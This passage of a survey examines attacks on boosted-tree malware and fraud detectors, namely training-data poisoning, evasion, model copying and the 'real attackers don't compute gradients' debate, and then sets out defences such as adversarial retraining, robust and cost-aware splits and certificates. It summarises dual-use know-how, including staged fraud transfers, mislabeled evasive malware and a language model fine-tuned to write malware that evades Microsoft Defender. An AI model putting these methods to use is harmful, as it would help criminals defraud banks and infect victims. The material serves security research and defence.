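The isolation forest removed every conspicuous file and less than 4% of the harmless ones. It worked only because the researchers had first reduced the data to the 32 most important features. With all the features, it found about 1% of the planted files. Clustering removed roughly a third of the harmless training data.

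None of the defences worked well against the blended mark, but that attack was weak because the model still caught 83% of the marked malware. So the attacker had to choose between a mark that was effective and one that was hard to find.

In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested eight existing defences against backdoors in malware detectors, with disappointing results. Compressing the feature space made some of the defences effective.

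### When evasive malware gets the wrong label

An attacker may not need a hidden mark to poison the training data. If altered malware evades the products that supply the labels, it enters the training data labeled as harmless, and the next model learns to classify similar files as harmless. Košťál and Jureček simulated this with evasive files they had generated. They trained 99 LightGBM models on each of two malware collections, varying the number of evasive files and the share that were mislabeled.

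In the collection sorted by malware family, a model trained without evasive files missed 26.1% of the evasive files in the test set. When mislabelled evasive files made up 0.5% of the training data, the model missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files was 0.9960 in both cases.

When no more than 10% of the same files were mislabelled, training on them generally made the model better at catching evasive malware, but at 20% or more it made the model clearly worse. In the second collection, sorted by type of malware, the model could tolerate about 20% wrong labels. Whether evasive files strengthen or weaken the next model therefore depends on how accurate the labelling products are.

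The jump to 92.8% is probably larger than a vendor would see. The planted and test files came from the same few attack tools, and the family collection had little variety. A model trained on it found only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection. The researchers also lacked the dates they needed to split the data by time. Their finding that F1 can hide the damage is more reliable, since Severi and colleagues found the same with a different attack.

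### Teaching a bank's model to expect larger payments

An attacker can poison a fraud model with transactions that look like a customer gradually spending more. Ventura's 2021–22 master's thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, simulates a thief with access to victims' online banking. The thief starts with transfers that resemble the victim's own. If the bank accepts them, they enter its training data as genuine, and after each retraining the thief tries larger or more frequent ones.

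The thesis tested eight detectors, including XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, with retraining every week or every two weeks. Each attack had 15 victims and lasted up to eight weeks. When the detector was retrained every two weeks, a cautious thief with full knowledge of it stole between €975,000 and more than €2.5 million through domestic transfers, or at least €65,000 per victim. Foreign transfers, which look more suspicious, brought in only €70,000 to €175,000. These ranges cover all the detectors, so they don't show whether boosted trees were easier or harder to poison than the others.

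A thief who knew nothing about the detector could stay hidden for more than 30 days with domestic transfers and for 3 to 30 days with foreign ones. Making larger transfers worked better than making more of them, which was more complicated and easier to notice.

The attack depends on the bank treating accepted transfers as genuine within a week or two. Most customers would soon notice losing €65,000, so a bank that waited 120 days for complaints would label many of the transfers as fraud before training on them. Waiting that long leaves the model out of date but would also protect it from this kind of poisoning. To keep the model both current and protected, a bank could retrain often on confirmed fraud but wait before treating new payments as genuine.

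### Who can get data into the training set?

Anyone can upload files to a public scanning service, and Severi and colleagues consider their attack within reach of a determined attacker. The number of files needed may be a bigger obstacle than access. One per cent of EMBER's training set is 6,000 files, but one per cent of the 150 million files that Elastic used would be 1.5 million. Severi and colleagues did not test a training set that large, so it is unclear whether a much smaller share would be enough. Vendors can also give more weight to files from their own customers, and the attacker has to know which features the model uses.

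It is harder for attackers to plant many records in a bank's training data, since each payment needs an account and some money. But Ventura's thief needed only a few victims, because the aim was to change which behavior the model classified as normal for those customers.

People have put false labels into shared malware feeds before. In 2010 the antivirus company Kaspersky marked ten harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal as an experiment, and as many as 14 other companies soon flagged them too. In 2015 Reuters described the experiment and reported claims by two former employees that Kaspersky had secretly tricked rivals into flagging harmless files. Kaspersky denied the claims.

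ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems run by the non-profit MITRE, describes another case from around 2020. Researchers at McAfee found that someone had uploaded many automatically altered variants of one ransomware family to a sharing platform. Some of the variants didn't run but still received the family's label. Both cases show that bad data can get into the feeds, though neither involved a known backdoor in a tree model.

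### Telling drift from an attack

A malware model's detection rate might fall from 95% to 90% because new malware families have appeared, because malware authors have learned to evade the model, or because an attacker poisoned its last training set. The detection rate alone can't distinguish these causes, since each one makes the model miss more malicious files.

A backdoor may hardly affect the rate at all. If a share m of malware carries the mark, the detection rate falls by

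m × (normal detection rate − detection rate for marked malware)

If 1% of malware is marked and detection of those files drops from 95% to 3%, the overall detection rate falls by only 0.92 percentage points. Ordinary month-to-month variation could easily hide that drop. A bank would have even more trouble noticing it, because its detection rate for the past few months is an estimate based on incomplete labels.

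When a model's detection rate falls, teams usually retrain it on the newest data. This helps if the cause is drift, but if the cause is poisoning, retraining may add more planted files to the training set.

Comparing an old model with a new one gives better evidence of why a file was missed. If both miss it, drift or evasion is the more likely explanation. If only the new model misses it, something in the recent training data changed the verdict. Ordinary retraining also changes some verdicts, as CrowdStrike's surprise false positives show, so this doesn't prove an attack. But if a group of these files shares the same unusual feature values, that is a good reason to examine the training files that also have those values.

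## What do real attackers do, and how exposed are deployed products?

Real attackers mostly get past detectors by trial and error. No well-documented public case shows a criminal calculating which changes would evade a boosted-tree model, as published search methods do. Antivirus products are still easy to evade under some conditions. In a test of 11 products this year, researchers altered malware so that, on average, 84% of it went undetected.

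Much of this evidence doesn't concern boosted trees, or people outside the companies can't tell whether it does. The table lists the main items, starting with the strongest kind of evidence, and only the last row certainly involves trees.

| Evidence | Kind | Was a tree model the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with valid digital signatures, 2019 | Crime | Unknown |
| Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector, 2022 | Crime | No, image classifiers |
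| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | Crime | No, face recognition |
| Bypass of Cylance's antivirus software, 2019 | Test on a commercial product | No, a neural network |
| Evasion of Proofpoint's spam filter | Test on a commercial product | Unknown |
| Language-model malware against Microsoft Defender, 2025 | Test on a commercial product | Unknown |
| Eleven antivirus products, 2026 | Test on commercial products | Unknown, since products combine several methods |
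| Surveys of firms, 2020 to 2022 | Opinion | Machine learning in general |
| Attacks on the EMBER models | Laboratory | Yes |

### Trial and error, for hire if necessary

Microsoft described in 2019 how attackers usually test each new version of their malware offline against antivirus products and keep adjusting it until it passes. They release it only after that, so the vendor starts at a disadvantage. Attackers who lack the skill or patience can buy evasion as a service from other criminals.

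This routine works the same way whether the detector uses trees, a neural network or a list of known patterns. Some laboratory attacks on trees, such as GAMMA, automate something close to it.

Attackers also sign their malware to make it look legitimate. A digital signature shows who published a program, and several malware families have carried valid ones, often because the attackers impersonated a registered business to get a certificate. One was the LockerGoga ransomware, which hit industrial companies in early 2019. EMBER's features include details of a file's signature, so a tree model trained on them could learn to give signed files lower malware scores and miss signed malware. Microsoft doesn't say which of its models, if any, LockerGoga fooled.

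Microsoft added a model that ignores every sign that a file is harmless, and reports that in an average month this was the only model to block malware on about 200,000 devices. The figure gives some idea of the scale of the problem, but it doesn't show how often attackers had added the harmless signs on purpose. The model is also a logistic regression, not a decision tree.

### Eight cases, one theft

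In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris reviewed eight well-known cases, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Criminals made money in only one. They stole photographs, animated them to pass a Chinese tax office's face check, and used the false identities to issue fraudulent invoices worth $77 million. The other seven were academic experiments, demonstrations by security researchers, a data leak, and a dispute between Google and Microsoft over search results. None is known to have involved a tree model.

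In 2019, researchers studied a copy of Cylance's antivirus software and worked out what kind of harmless content its model favoured. When they added such content to malware, the product let it through. The model was a neural network, but adding harmless content was also among the most effective changes against EMBER's boosted trees. Raff and colleagues consider the Cylance attack practical and think criminals had a clear motive to use it, though perhaps no one has confirmed its use in a crime.

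Proofpoint's spam filter left information about its assessment in the emails it processed. Researchers collected this information, trained a copy of the filter on it, and used the copy to find messages that would pass the original. The rest of Proofpoint's detection system still worked and could still have stopped those messages.

### The argument that real attackers don't compute gradients

The best-known case against taking laboratory attacks at face value is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), several of whom worked in industry, including at Meta and Norton. They argue that real attackers make guesses based on what they know of their trade, because guessing takes less effort than the mathematics in research papers and works well enough.

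The researchers first searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The term "evasion" produced two results and "adversarial machine learning" six. They then examined data from a security company whose detector classifies web pages by their appearance. In July 2022, the detector marked 9,174 pages as uncertain, and these were passed to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them and stopped when they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion.

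The phishers used simple tricks. They changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and cropped something on 20. On other pages they misspelt "password" or left out the company's name. Phishers have used some of these methods for decades to confuse software that reads text in images.

This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses sophisticated ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector couldn't classify with confidence. It might confidently classify a carefully calculated page as harmless, and that page would never reach the analysts. Analysts also can't tell from a finished page how its author designed it. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this, and ended a 2023 talk on the paper by saying they could not prove their claim yet.

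Their second argument is that a model is only one part of a product. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth examines the content, which is what most research attacks try to disguise. A spammer who tries hundreds of variations to see what passes is likely to fail at the first layer. A blocked spammer can't tell which layer blocked the post, and the same post may get a different response on another day. The layers use neural networks, simpler models and hand-written rules. Trees may be among the simpler models, but Apruzzese and colleagues don't say.

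Cost is the third argument. In a 2021 contest, teams had six weeks to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors with as few queries as possible. Four teams succeeded completely:

| Place | Queries | When the team finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 42 at the latest |

The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished a month before the winners, a team of two. The fourth-placed team probably automated its queries and may have spent the least human effort. Most laboratory studies of evasion compare attacks by the number of queries they use, which would rank these four entrants in the wrong order for a criminal who cares about time.

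In a 2020 malware contest, the winning defence combined signatures, machine learning and a check for attackers who submit many similar files. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants sent. But the winning attackers got all 50 of their files past every detector by hiding each one inside another program.

### Replies to the argument

Vendors tend to agree with Apruzzese and colleagues. In 2022, the antivirus company Sophos said such attacks were not its main concern. Its head of AI, Konstantin Berlin, explained that plenty of ordinary malware already gets through, so there is little reason to prioritize an exotic kind. For a criminal, the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied, working malware with no telltale marks. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale.

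Battista Biggio, one of GAMMA's designers, replied that automated searches are still useful for finding a detector's blind spots and that the published attacks were never meant to defeat a complete commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the two sides had different attackers in mind. Sophos was thinking of someone who sends malware to thousands of targets, while researchers often imagine someone who needs to fool one target once. The second kind matters too, since the attack on Ireland's health service began with a single file.

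Another reply is that an attacker can search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, instead of calculating which ones are most promising. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) agrees with Apruzzese and colleagues on network intrusion. It repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made without any access to the model.

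Attackers don't compute gradients against boosted trees, because the trees' scores have no gradient to compute. This fact reveals little about how exposed the trees are, since the attacks that work best on them from outside are forms of organised trial and error. Criminals already do this by hand, and how far they have automated it is an open question.

Academic research has done little to show what real attackers do or how exposed deployed products are. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that the four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% used images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion. Only a fifth included a system in real use.

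### What practitioners say

Apruzzese and colleagues summarise several surveys of how firms think about these attacks, though the surveys don't measure how often the attacks happen. In 2020, most of 28 companies did not know how they would respond to an attack on their models, and poisoning worried them most. Only six of the companies were ready to assign staff to the problem, according to Raff and colleagues, who cite the same survey. Interviews published in 2022 found that most developers lacked the knowledge to secure their models, although a third of them felt uneasy about it. When researchers asked hundreds of practitioners that year about defending against such attacks, the general response was "Why do so?"

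That indifference may be reasonable if attacks are rare, but it could also mean that firms aren't looking. A company with nobody assigned to the problem is unlikely to recognise a deliberate evasion among its ordinary errors, and will truthfully report that it has seen none. In 2020, the research firm Gartner predicted that 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoning, model theft or adversarial inputs by 2022, but nothing in the public record shows a share close to that.

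These surveys are also at least four years old. They cover machine learning in general and have no findings specific to fraud teams or antivirus companies that rely on trees.

### Models on the customer's computer and models in the cloud

An attacker can install a consumer antivirus product, disconnect the machine from the internet and scan as many files as they like without the vendor seeing. They can also take the software apart. If it contains a tree model, its files contain every split point and leaf weight, and an attacker who finds them can use the white-box searches described earlier. Elastic's tree models are small enough to run on customers' machines, and the model that flagged Emotet was running on a customer's machine.

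Attackers can't test malware privately against a cloud model. According to Microsoft, they must either release it without that test or run the test where the company can watch. Testing can also give Microsoft the malware itself, because Defender may upload a copy, as it did with Emotet.

This protection is limited because an attacker can still perfect a file against the local part of a product and hope it also gets past the cloud part. The vendor also has to notice a handful of test files among millions of scans. Microsoft was promoting its own product when it made this argument, and it gives no figures for how many attackers it has caught this way.

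Raff and colleagues believe that most companies don't need models built to resist attack, with two exceptions. These are products that reach the attacker's own machine, and banks, where the rewards are high and the attacks never stop. Fraud models, however, resemble cloud-based products because they run on the bank's servers, and every test an attacker makes is a real payment that the bank records.

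### Copying a tree model from its answers

An attacker who can't get the model's files can instead build a copy from its answers. *BarkBeetle* (2025), a paper on stealing decision trees, distinguishes three goals: a copy that behaves identically on every input, one that closely matches the original, and a model that is merely as accurate. A close match is enough for most evasion if it holds for inputs similar to the attacker's own files or payments.

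Explaining a model's decisions makes the model much easier to copy exactly. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed a decision, and lenders can use it to show refused applicants what to improve. In the three-tree example, the bank blocks a payment of 150 from a 10-day-old account with 5 payments in the last hour. The smallest change that would let the payment through is lowering those 5 payments to 3, so an explanation would reveal the third tree's split point.

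Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, turned this into a method that is certain to produce an exact copy. Each explanation reveals a split point, which divides the range of possible inputs in two. The method then repeats the process in each part until no part contains two different verdicts. If feature i has sᵢ split points and there are m features, their formula for the worst case simplifies to

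queries = 2 × (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … × (s_m + 1) − 1

The worst case is 15 queries for the three-tree model. For the earlier model with 15 features and 20 split points per feature, it is about 1.4 × 10²⁰, which is too many to be practical. Copying a real model usually takes far fewer queries than the worst case, because many split points don't affect the verdict. When Khouna and colleagues copied random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest.

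However, those forests used a dataset with only five features, and the experiments did not include boosted trees, although the theory covers them. The method also needs the exact nearest counterfactual every time, which an outsider cannot get from a fraud detector that returns only "approved" or "declined".

A second line of research assumes a more powerful attacker. Some firms run their models on rented servers, inside a protected area of the processor that even the server's operator should not be able to read. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest operator and could still observe which way each test in a tree went. They copied ten single trees perfectly, using between 55 and 20,632 queries per tree. An older attack that saw only the models' answers copied one perfectly.

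Sander and colleagues expect their method to recover the tests in every tree of a forest, leaving only the values in the leaves to estimate, but they haven't tried it. Many people regard combining trees as a defence against copying because an outsider sees only the total. The software they attacked did not include XGBoost or LightGBM. Their attacker also has to control the server, which rules out an ordinary fraudster with a stolen card.

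Someone who wants to evade a model has a reason to steal it, because they need to know where that particular model goes wrong, and a better one would be less useful to them. Raff and colleagues doubt that anyone would bother to steal a model, since the thief ends up with something no better than the original and might as well build their own. Their argument makes sense for a business competitor but doesn't apply to evasion.

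### The test of 11 antivirus products

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of commercial products. It examined 11 Windows antivirus products, including Windows Defender, Kaspersky and McAfee, using about 241,000 files, half of them malicious. The products gave only a verdict on each file, and none limited the number of scans.

Averaged across the products, the verdict on 93.26% of the malicious files depended on fewer than 20 bytes, though the files could be as large as a megabyte. This suggests that the products recognised most of them by short, fixed patterns rather than by a statistical judgement of the whole file. Changing 20 bytes in a one-megabyte file moves the share of any byte value by at most 0.002 percentage points, which would hardly change EMBER's byte counts. A check on ClamAV, an open-source product whose patterns are public,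 supports this reading. In 97% of the cases where Yang and colleagues could locate the pattern that had triggered an alarm, it overlapped with the bytes they had identified.

The bytes don't rule out trees altogether. Some of them were in the file's header, and a tree can split on a header field, so changing one byte could send a file down a different branch. Yang and colleagues also couldn't see how the products worked internally.

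The choice of files probably made fixed patterns look more important than they are. Three quarters of the malware came from two public collections that were about five years old, so vendors had plenty of time to write patterns for it. Learned models matter most for files nobody has seen before, like those in EMBER2024's challenge set, and this test provides little evidence about them. Yang and colleagues also left out the 7% or so of cases that depended on 20 bytes or more, where a learned model is most likely to have decided the verdict. They acknowledge that this omission may favour simple detection rules.

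They then trained a neural network to imitate each product. The copies agreed with the originals on 97.43% of test files. A perfect detector would have agreed on only 91.46%, the share of files that the products classified correctly. The copies agreed more often because they had also learned the products' mistakes. Two models from an earlier study by Rigaki and Garcia, which use EMBER's features, agreed with the products on about 94.5% of files. For the seven products that the researchers could follow over time, the copies' agreement fell only from 97.53% to 95.94% in seven months, despite the vendors' updates.

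Yang and colleagues used the copies to decide which parts of the malware to alter, choosing those that affected each product's verdict. An average of 83.78% of the altered malware then evaded detection. When they ran a sample of 48 altered programs, about 92% still worked. If that rate holds for the rest, roughly 77% of the malware both evaded detection and worked.

GAMMA got most malware past the EMBER model but only 9.43% past the same products. The comparison puts GAMMA at a disadvantage, because it had to be tuned on the copies, which Yang and colleagues had trained to withstand added content. Even so, the gap fits the finding about fixed patterns, since adding harmless content changes the statistics that a tree model relies on but leaves a telltale pattern intact. An attack that beats a laboratory tree model may therefore do badly against a product that contains one, and the reverse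 may also be true.

The researchers also used this knowledge to cause false alarms. When they added short pieces of malware to harmless programs, nine of the products flagged an average of 81% of the altered programs. An attacker could do the same to make a product block legitimate software.

All these results come from scanning files without running them. A complete product can also monitor what a program does and query the vendor's servers, so the 83.78% figure doesn't measure how much of this malware would succeed on a customer's computer.

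### Malware from a language model

For a 2025 demonstration, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank spent three months and about $1,500 training Qwen 2.5, an openly available language model, to write malware that could evade Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for businesses. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender*, about 8% of the model's output evaded it completely, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's model and less than 0.5% for DeepSeek's.

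Even an 8% success rate is useful to a criminal, who needs only one file that works. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance, an attacker needs 12.5 attempts on average, and 20 attempts give an 81% chance of at least one success. The training also automates the old routine of adjusting malware until it passes. It's unclear from the report which part of Defender the successful files got past, so the result may have nothing to do with trees. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so 8% is unlikely to be the limit today.

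Attackers also use AI for other purposes. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the FBI have both warned about criminals' use of it.

Such warnings don't by themselves show that attackers have become better at fooling classifiers. But AI could make evasion easier indirectly, because trial and error works better when each attempt takes little time and effort.

### How fraudsters avoid the model's questions

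Common fraud tactics don't require any knowledge of a bank's model. They make the payment look ordinary before the model scores it, and the three-tree example shows why that works.

- **Card testing.** Thieves who buy a list of stolen card numbers make very small payments to find out which cards still work. Visa calls the automated version enumeration. A payment of 1 from a new account, with no more than 3 payments in an hour, scores −1.3 in the example and passes. The amount tells the model almost nothing. A bank has a better chance if it counts small payments across many cards at the same shop.
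- **Mule accounts.** A money mule lets criminals move stolen money through their own bank account, sometimes without realising what it is. Europol has coordinated repeated operations against mules and the people who recruit them. A mule's account may be years old, which gives the criminals a feature that they could not otherwise fake. In the example, an account that is at least 30 days old can send any amount at up to 3 payments an hour, while a new account is limited to 200 at that rate.
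- **Scams in which the victim pays.** A criminal who poses as a bank or a builder persuades the customer to send the money. The customer uses their own account and their usual phone. A single payment of 5,000 from a two-year-old account scores −1.3, so it passes as well.

In the third case, almost every feature that describes the customer is genuine. Locking features so that a fraudster can't change them mattered a lot in FraudBench, but it doesn't help here because the fraudster doesn't need to change them. The bank needs other signals, such as whether the customer has paid this recipient before or whether other victims have.

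Card testing is the closest fraudsters come to querying a model, though they are usually checking whether the card works rather than testing the detector. If a payment is approved, they learn that the card works and the detector didn't block it, but if it is refused, they can't tell whether the card or the detector was the reason.

None of this shows how often fraudsters study a bank's detector and adapt to it. They certainly adapt to results, since tactics that stop making money fall out of use. That can gradually lead them to a model's weak spots even if none of them knows that the bank uses a model.

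### Why firms publish so little

A firm that describes a successful evasion shows other criminals what works and may alarm its customers. Examples of evasions also tend to contain private data about customers or employees. Apruzzese and colleagues add that employers often forbid the release of code because it could show attackers how a system is built. Some of them have worked under such restrictions.

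Vendors also have less at stake than their customers. If ransomware gets past an antivirus product and the customer pays the ransom, the vendor usually doesn't have to cover the loss under its contract, and may earn money by helping with the recovery. The customer has more reason to investigate but can't inspect how the product works.

Firms never learn enough about many evasions to publish them. A bank may write off a missed fraud without asking why the model missed it. Even a careful investigator who has the altered file can seldom tell whether the attacker searched systematically for changes that would evade the model or made a lucky guess.

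The number of public cases is therefore a poor guide to the number of attacks. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose criminals deliberately evaded tree models 1,000 times a year, defenders recognised 5% of these evasions as deliberate, and firms published 1% of the recognised cases. The public would then hear of one case every two years.

Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that firms release the attacks they find in their private data, or at least describe them in enough detail for researchers to recreate them. They released the 100 phishing pages for anyone to download. No bank or antivirus maker is known to have published a comparable set of real inputs that got past its boosted trees.

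## Which defences make boosted trees harder to evade, and what do they cost?

Defenders can make boosted trees much harder to evade, but the model then usually misses more malware, raises more false alarms or takes longer to train. Retraining on altered files is one of the defences with the fewest drawbacks. In one malware test, it raised the share of files that withstood every attack from 75% to about 95%, with no loss of accuracy. However, that test used existing attack tools, and none of the defences stops every change an attacker could make.

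A defence can also look strong only because it was tested against a weak attack, such as ZOO on the phishing model. The table therefore gives the strongest attacker that each main defence has been tested against.

| Defence | Strongest attacker in the main tests |
|---|---|
| Retraining on evasions | Full knowledge of the hardened model, on handwritten digits |
| Robust and cost-aware splits | Full knowledge of the trees and, in the cost-aware test, of the assumed costs |
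| Verified properties and monotone constraints | Full knowledge, but only for the changes that the proof covers |
| Features that are hard to change | Existing attack tools that query the detector |
| Stacked models | Simulated faults, with no attacker adapting to the stack |

### Retraining on evasions

A firm can alter cases to fool its own model, label them correctly and train the model on them. Kantchelian and colleagues built this into the training of their digit classifier and called it adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, they used their fast search to alter all 11,876 training images, changing up to 28 of the 784 pixels in each to mislead the current model as much as possible. They then trained the new tree on both the originals and the altered copies. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images.

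The hardened model needed deeper trees, with up to six tests on a path instead of four, but its error rate was slightly lower (0.20%, compared with 0.25%). It was the hardest model in the comparison to evade under L0, which counts the changed pixels, but easier to evade than the original under L1, L2 and L∞. Training it to resist large changes to a few pixels had made it more sensitive to small changes spread over many.

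Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the order of training causes the problem. The first trees are trained before the search has produced most of the altered images, and they stay in the model unchanged. Neural networks don't have this problem because retraining adjusts the whole network.

Rajhans and Khawarev used a simpler method on their phishing detector. They ran Square Attack on the training data, added altered copies equal in number to a quarter of the original set, and retrained the model. XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 36.2% to about 75%, but an ordinary random forest did about as well without any retraining.

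The best result for malware comes from *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025). They trained boosted trees on EMBER's features and tried eight existing attacks on 200 malicious files that the model had detected, allowing 60 seconds per attack. The model still detected 75.0% of the files after all eight attacks. Retraining using 1,033 altered files raised this to about 95%, and the AUC barely changed (97.5% before, 97.6% after).

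The altered training files probably came from the same tools as the test attacks, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to resist the kinds of attack it was trained on. The labels also have to be correct, since Košťál and Jureček found that mislabelled evasive files made the next model worse. There is less evidence for payments, where FraudBench tested its defences only on neural networks.

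### Splits that still work after an attack

Hongge Chen's team built robustness into every tree from the start. Ordinary training scores each possible split on the cases as they are. Their method assumes that an attacker can move every feature of every case by up to ε (epsilon), and scores the split after the most damaging moves:

chosen split = the split with the highest value of (lowest gain over all changes of up to ε)

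The forty invented payments from earlier show the difference. Splitting them at an amount of 200 had a gain of 2.69, ignoring the fixed penalty γ. Suppose an attacker can change an amount by up to 20, four of the eight frauds above 200 are between 200 and 220, and no other payments are within 20 of the split. If the attacker lowers those four to 200, the gain falls to 0.11. A split on account age with a gain of 1 would then be better, provided no account's age was close enough to the split point to cross it.

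Finding the exact worst case would take too long, because each record near the split could end up on either side, and 30 such records have more than a billion possible arrangements. Hongge Chen and colleagues check only four: no record moves, all the nearby records go left, all go right, or they all swap sides. They then use the lowest of the four gains. This adds so little computation that they could train on 10.5 million particle-physics records.

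The table compares ordinary and robust boosted trees. The distance is the average L∞ change that a black-box attack needed, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.215 | 0.411 |
| Web spam | 99.2% | 98.3% | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Ten handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.0% | 0.072 | 0.373 |
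| HIGGS (particle physics) | 76.0% | 70.9% | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| cod-rna (genetics) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.053 | 0.062 |

The digit model became five times as hard to fool without losing accuracy, while the genetics model lost 8.5 percentage points of accuracy and gained very little protection. On web spam, the distance an attacker had to move an input to evade the model doubled, but so did the error rate.

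The web-spam distances are also probably far too large, because the exact search ran out of time on these models and the researchers used the black-box attack instead. When Zhang and colleagues later ran an exact search on ordinary trees for web spam, they found evasions at a distance of 0.0008, a thirtieth of the 0.024 in the table. The robust model may also have evasions at much smaller distances that the black-box attack missed. On the smaller models where the exact search did finish, robust training increased the distance by a factor of 1.2 to 4.9.

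Later methods give the defender more control over the assumed attacker. TREANT lets the defender write rules for what an attacker can do, but it runs a slow solver for every split, according to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021). *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2020) introduces GROOT, which is about a hundred times faster. GROOT scores each split by the worst Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the labels in a leaf are, that an attacker could cause. One setting controls how much accuracy on ordinary cases the defender gives up for robustness. GROOT builds single trees and random forests, so a bank with a boosted model would have to switch to another kind of model to use it.

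Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared several of these methods on six datasets, including IEEE-CIS. Random forests did best for the time they took to train, both with GROOT and with a version of Hongge Chen's method. TREANT often failed to finish within 48 hours, even though the researchers had cut the large datasets to 10,000 cases. On the larger or more complex datasets, including IEEE-CIS, smaller changes were enough to fool ordinary forests when their trees were deeper. Limiting tree depth may therefore be an easy partial defence, although they did not test it as one.

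### Giving each feature a price

Using a single limit, ε, for every feature treats all features as equally easy to change. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead sets separate limits for raising and lowering each feature. The limit is wide for changes that are very easy for the attacker to make, and narrow or zero for hard ones.

The test case was a detector that used 25 features to identify spam links on Twitter. One feature was the average number of web domains that share a server with a link's final page. Spammers need "bulletproof" hosting, from companies that ignore complaints, and it is expensive, so they put many domains on a few servers. Raising the average costs them almost nothing, but lowering it means renting more servers.

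The program takes the cases that could cross a split one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. On four standard datasets, with the same limit on changes to every feature, this usually found a more damaging arrangement than Hongge Chen's four checks. On average, fooling the resulting models took changes 1.25 times as large as fooling models built with Chen's checks.

Yizheng Chen and colleagues tested the spam detector by running Kantchelian's exact search with full knowledge of the trees. They changed the search to minimise total cost instead of distance, using the same ranking of features as in training. The table shows some of the results, with the cost of evading the ordinary model set to 1.

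| Largest change assumed in training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Cost of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 99.38% | 0.89% | 1 |
| 3% for every feature | 96.59% | 5.49% | 8.0 |
| 10% for every feature | 91.89% | 11.96% | 15.6 |
| 0 to 8%, depending on cost | 98.24% | 2.05% | 9.9 |
| 0 to 12%, depending on cost | 96.54% | 4.09% | 10.6 |
| 0 to 20%, depending on cost | 96.96% | 4.10% | 6.4 |
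| 0 to 32%, depending on cost | 93.85% | 9.62% | 3.4 |

(The two rows with one limit for every feature use Hongge Chen's method.)

The paper highlights the model with the 10.6-fold increase, but the one with limits of up to 8% is a better compromise because it is almost as hard to evade and raises half as many false alarms. It would still flag about 20,500 of every million harmless links, compared with 8,900 for the ordinary model. Designing a model for a stronger attacker did not reliably improve it, since the model with the widest limits was worse on every measure than the one with the narrowest.

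These costs are based on the researchers' own ranking of the features, not on sums of money, and a spammer with cheap access to servers would face different costs. A bank could use the same approach by letting the payment amount change freely in training but the account age hardly at all. The trees would then rely less on the amount, but nobody in these studies tried this on payments.

### What a certificate guarantees

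When Kantchelian's exact search finds no evasion within a distance ε of an input, this certifies that no change of that size or smaller can alter the input's classification. Zaro's results for network detectors were certificates of this kind. Researchers usually report the share of test cases that have a certificate.

Such a certificate covers only one input. In the three-tree example, changing the amount alone can't get the payment of 240 from a new account with 5 payments in an hour past the model, because its score never falls below 0.3. If the same account has made only 3 payments, the score starts at 0.2, and lowering the amount brings it down to −1.3, so the payment passes. A high share of certified test cases may therefore mean little once attackers send a different kind of payment or file.

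The certificate also doesn't cover larger changes or show that the original verdict was right. Gerlach and colleagues found that the time needed to verify a model rose steeply with the number and depth of its trees, and that the good models that were quick to train tended to be slow to verify.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, a later paper by Yizheng Chen's group, proved properties that hold for every possible input. One is stability, which limits how much a single feature can move the score:

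|score(x) − score(x′)| ≤ c whenever x and x′ differ only in that feature

In the three-tree model, c is 1.5 for the amount, so any payment that scores at least 1.5 stays blocked however much the fraudster changes the amount. A related property protects confident verdicts. A fraud probability of 0.98 corresponds to a score of 3.89, so if no easily changed feature can lower the score by more than 3.89, changing one of them can't reverse a fraud verdict with a probability of 0.98 or higher.

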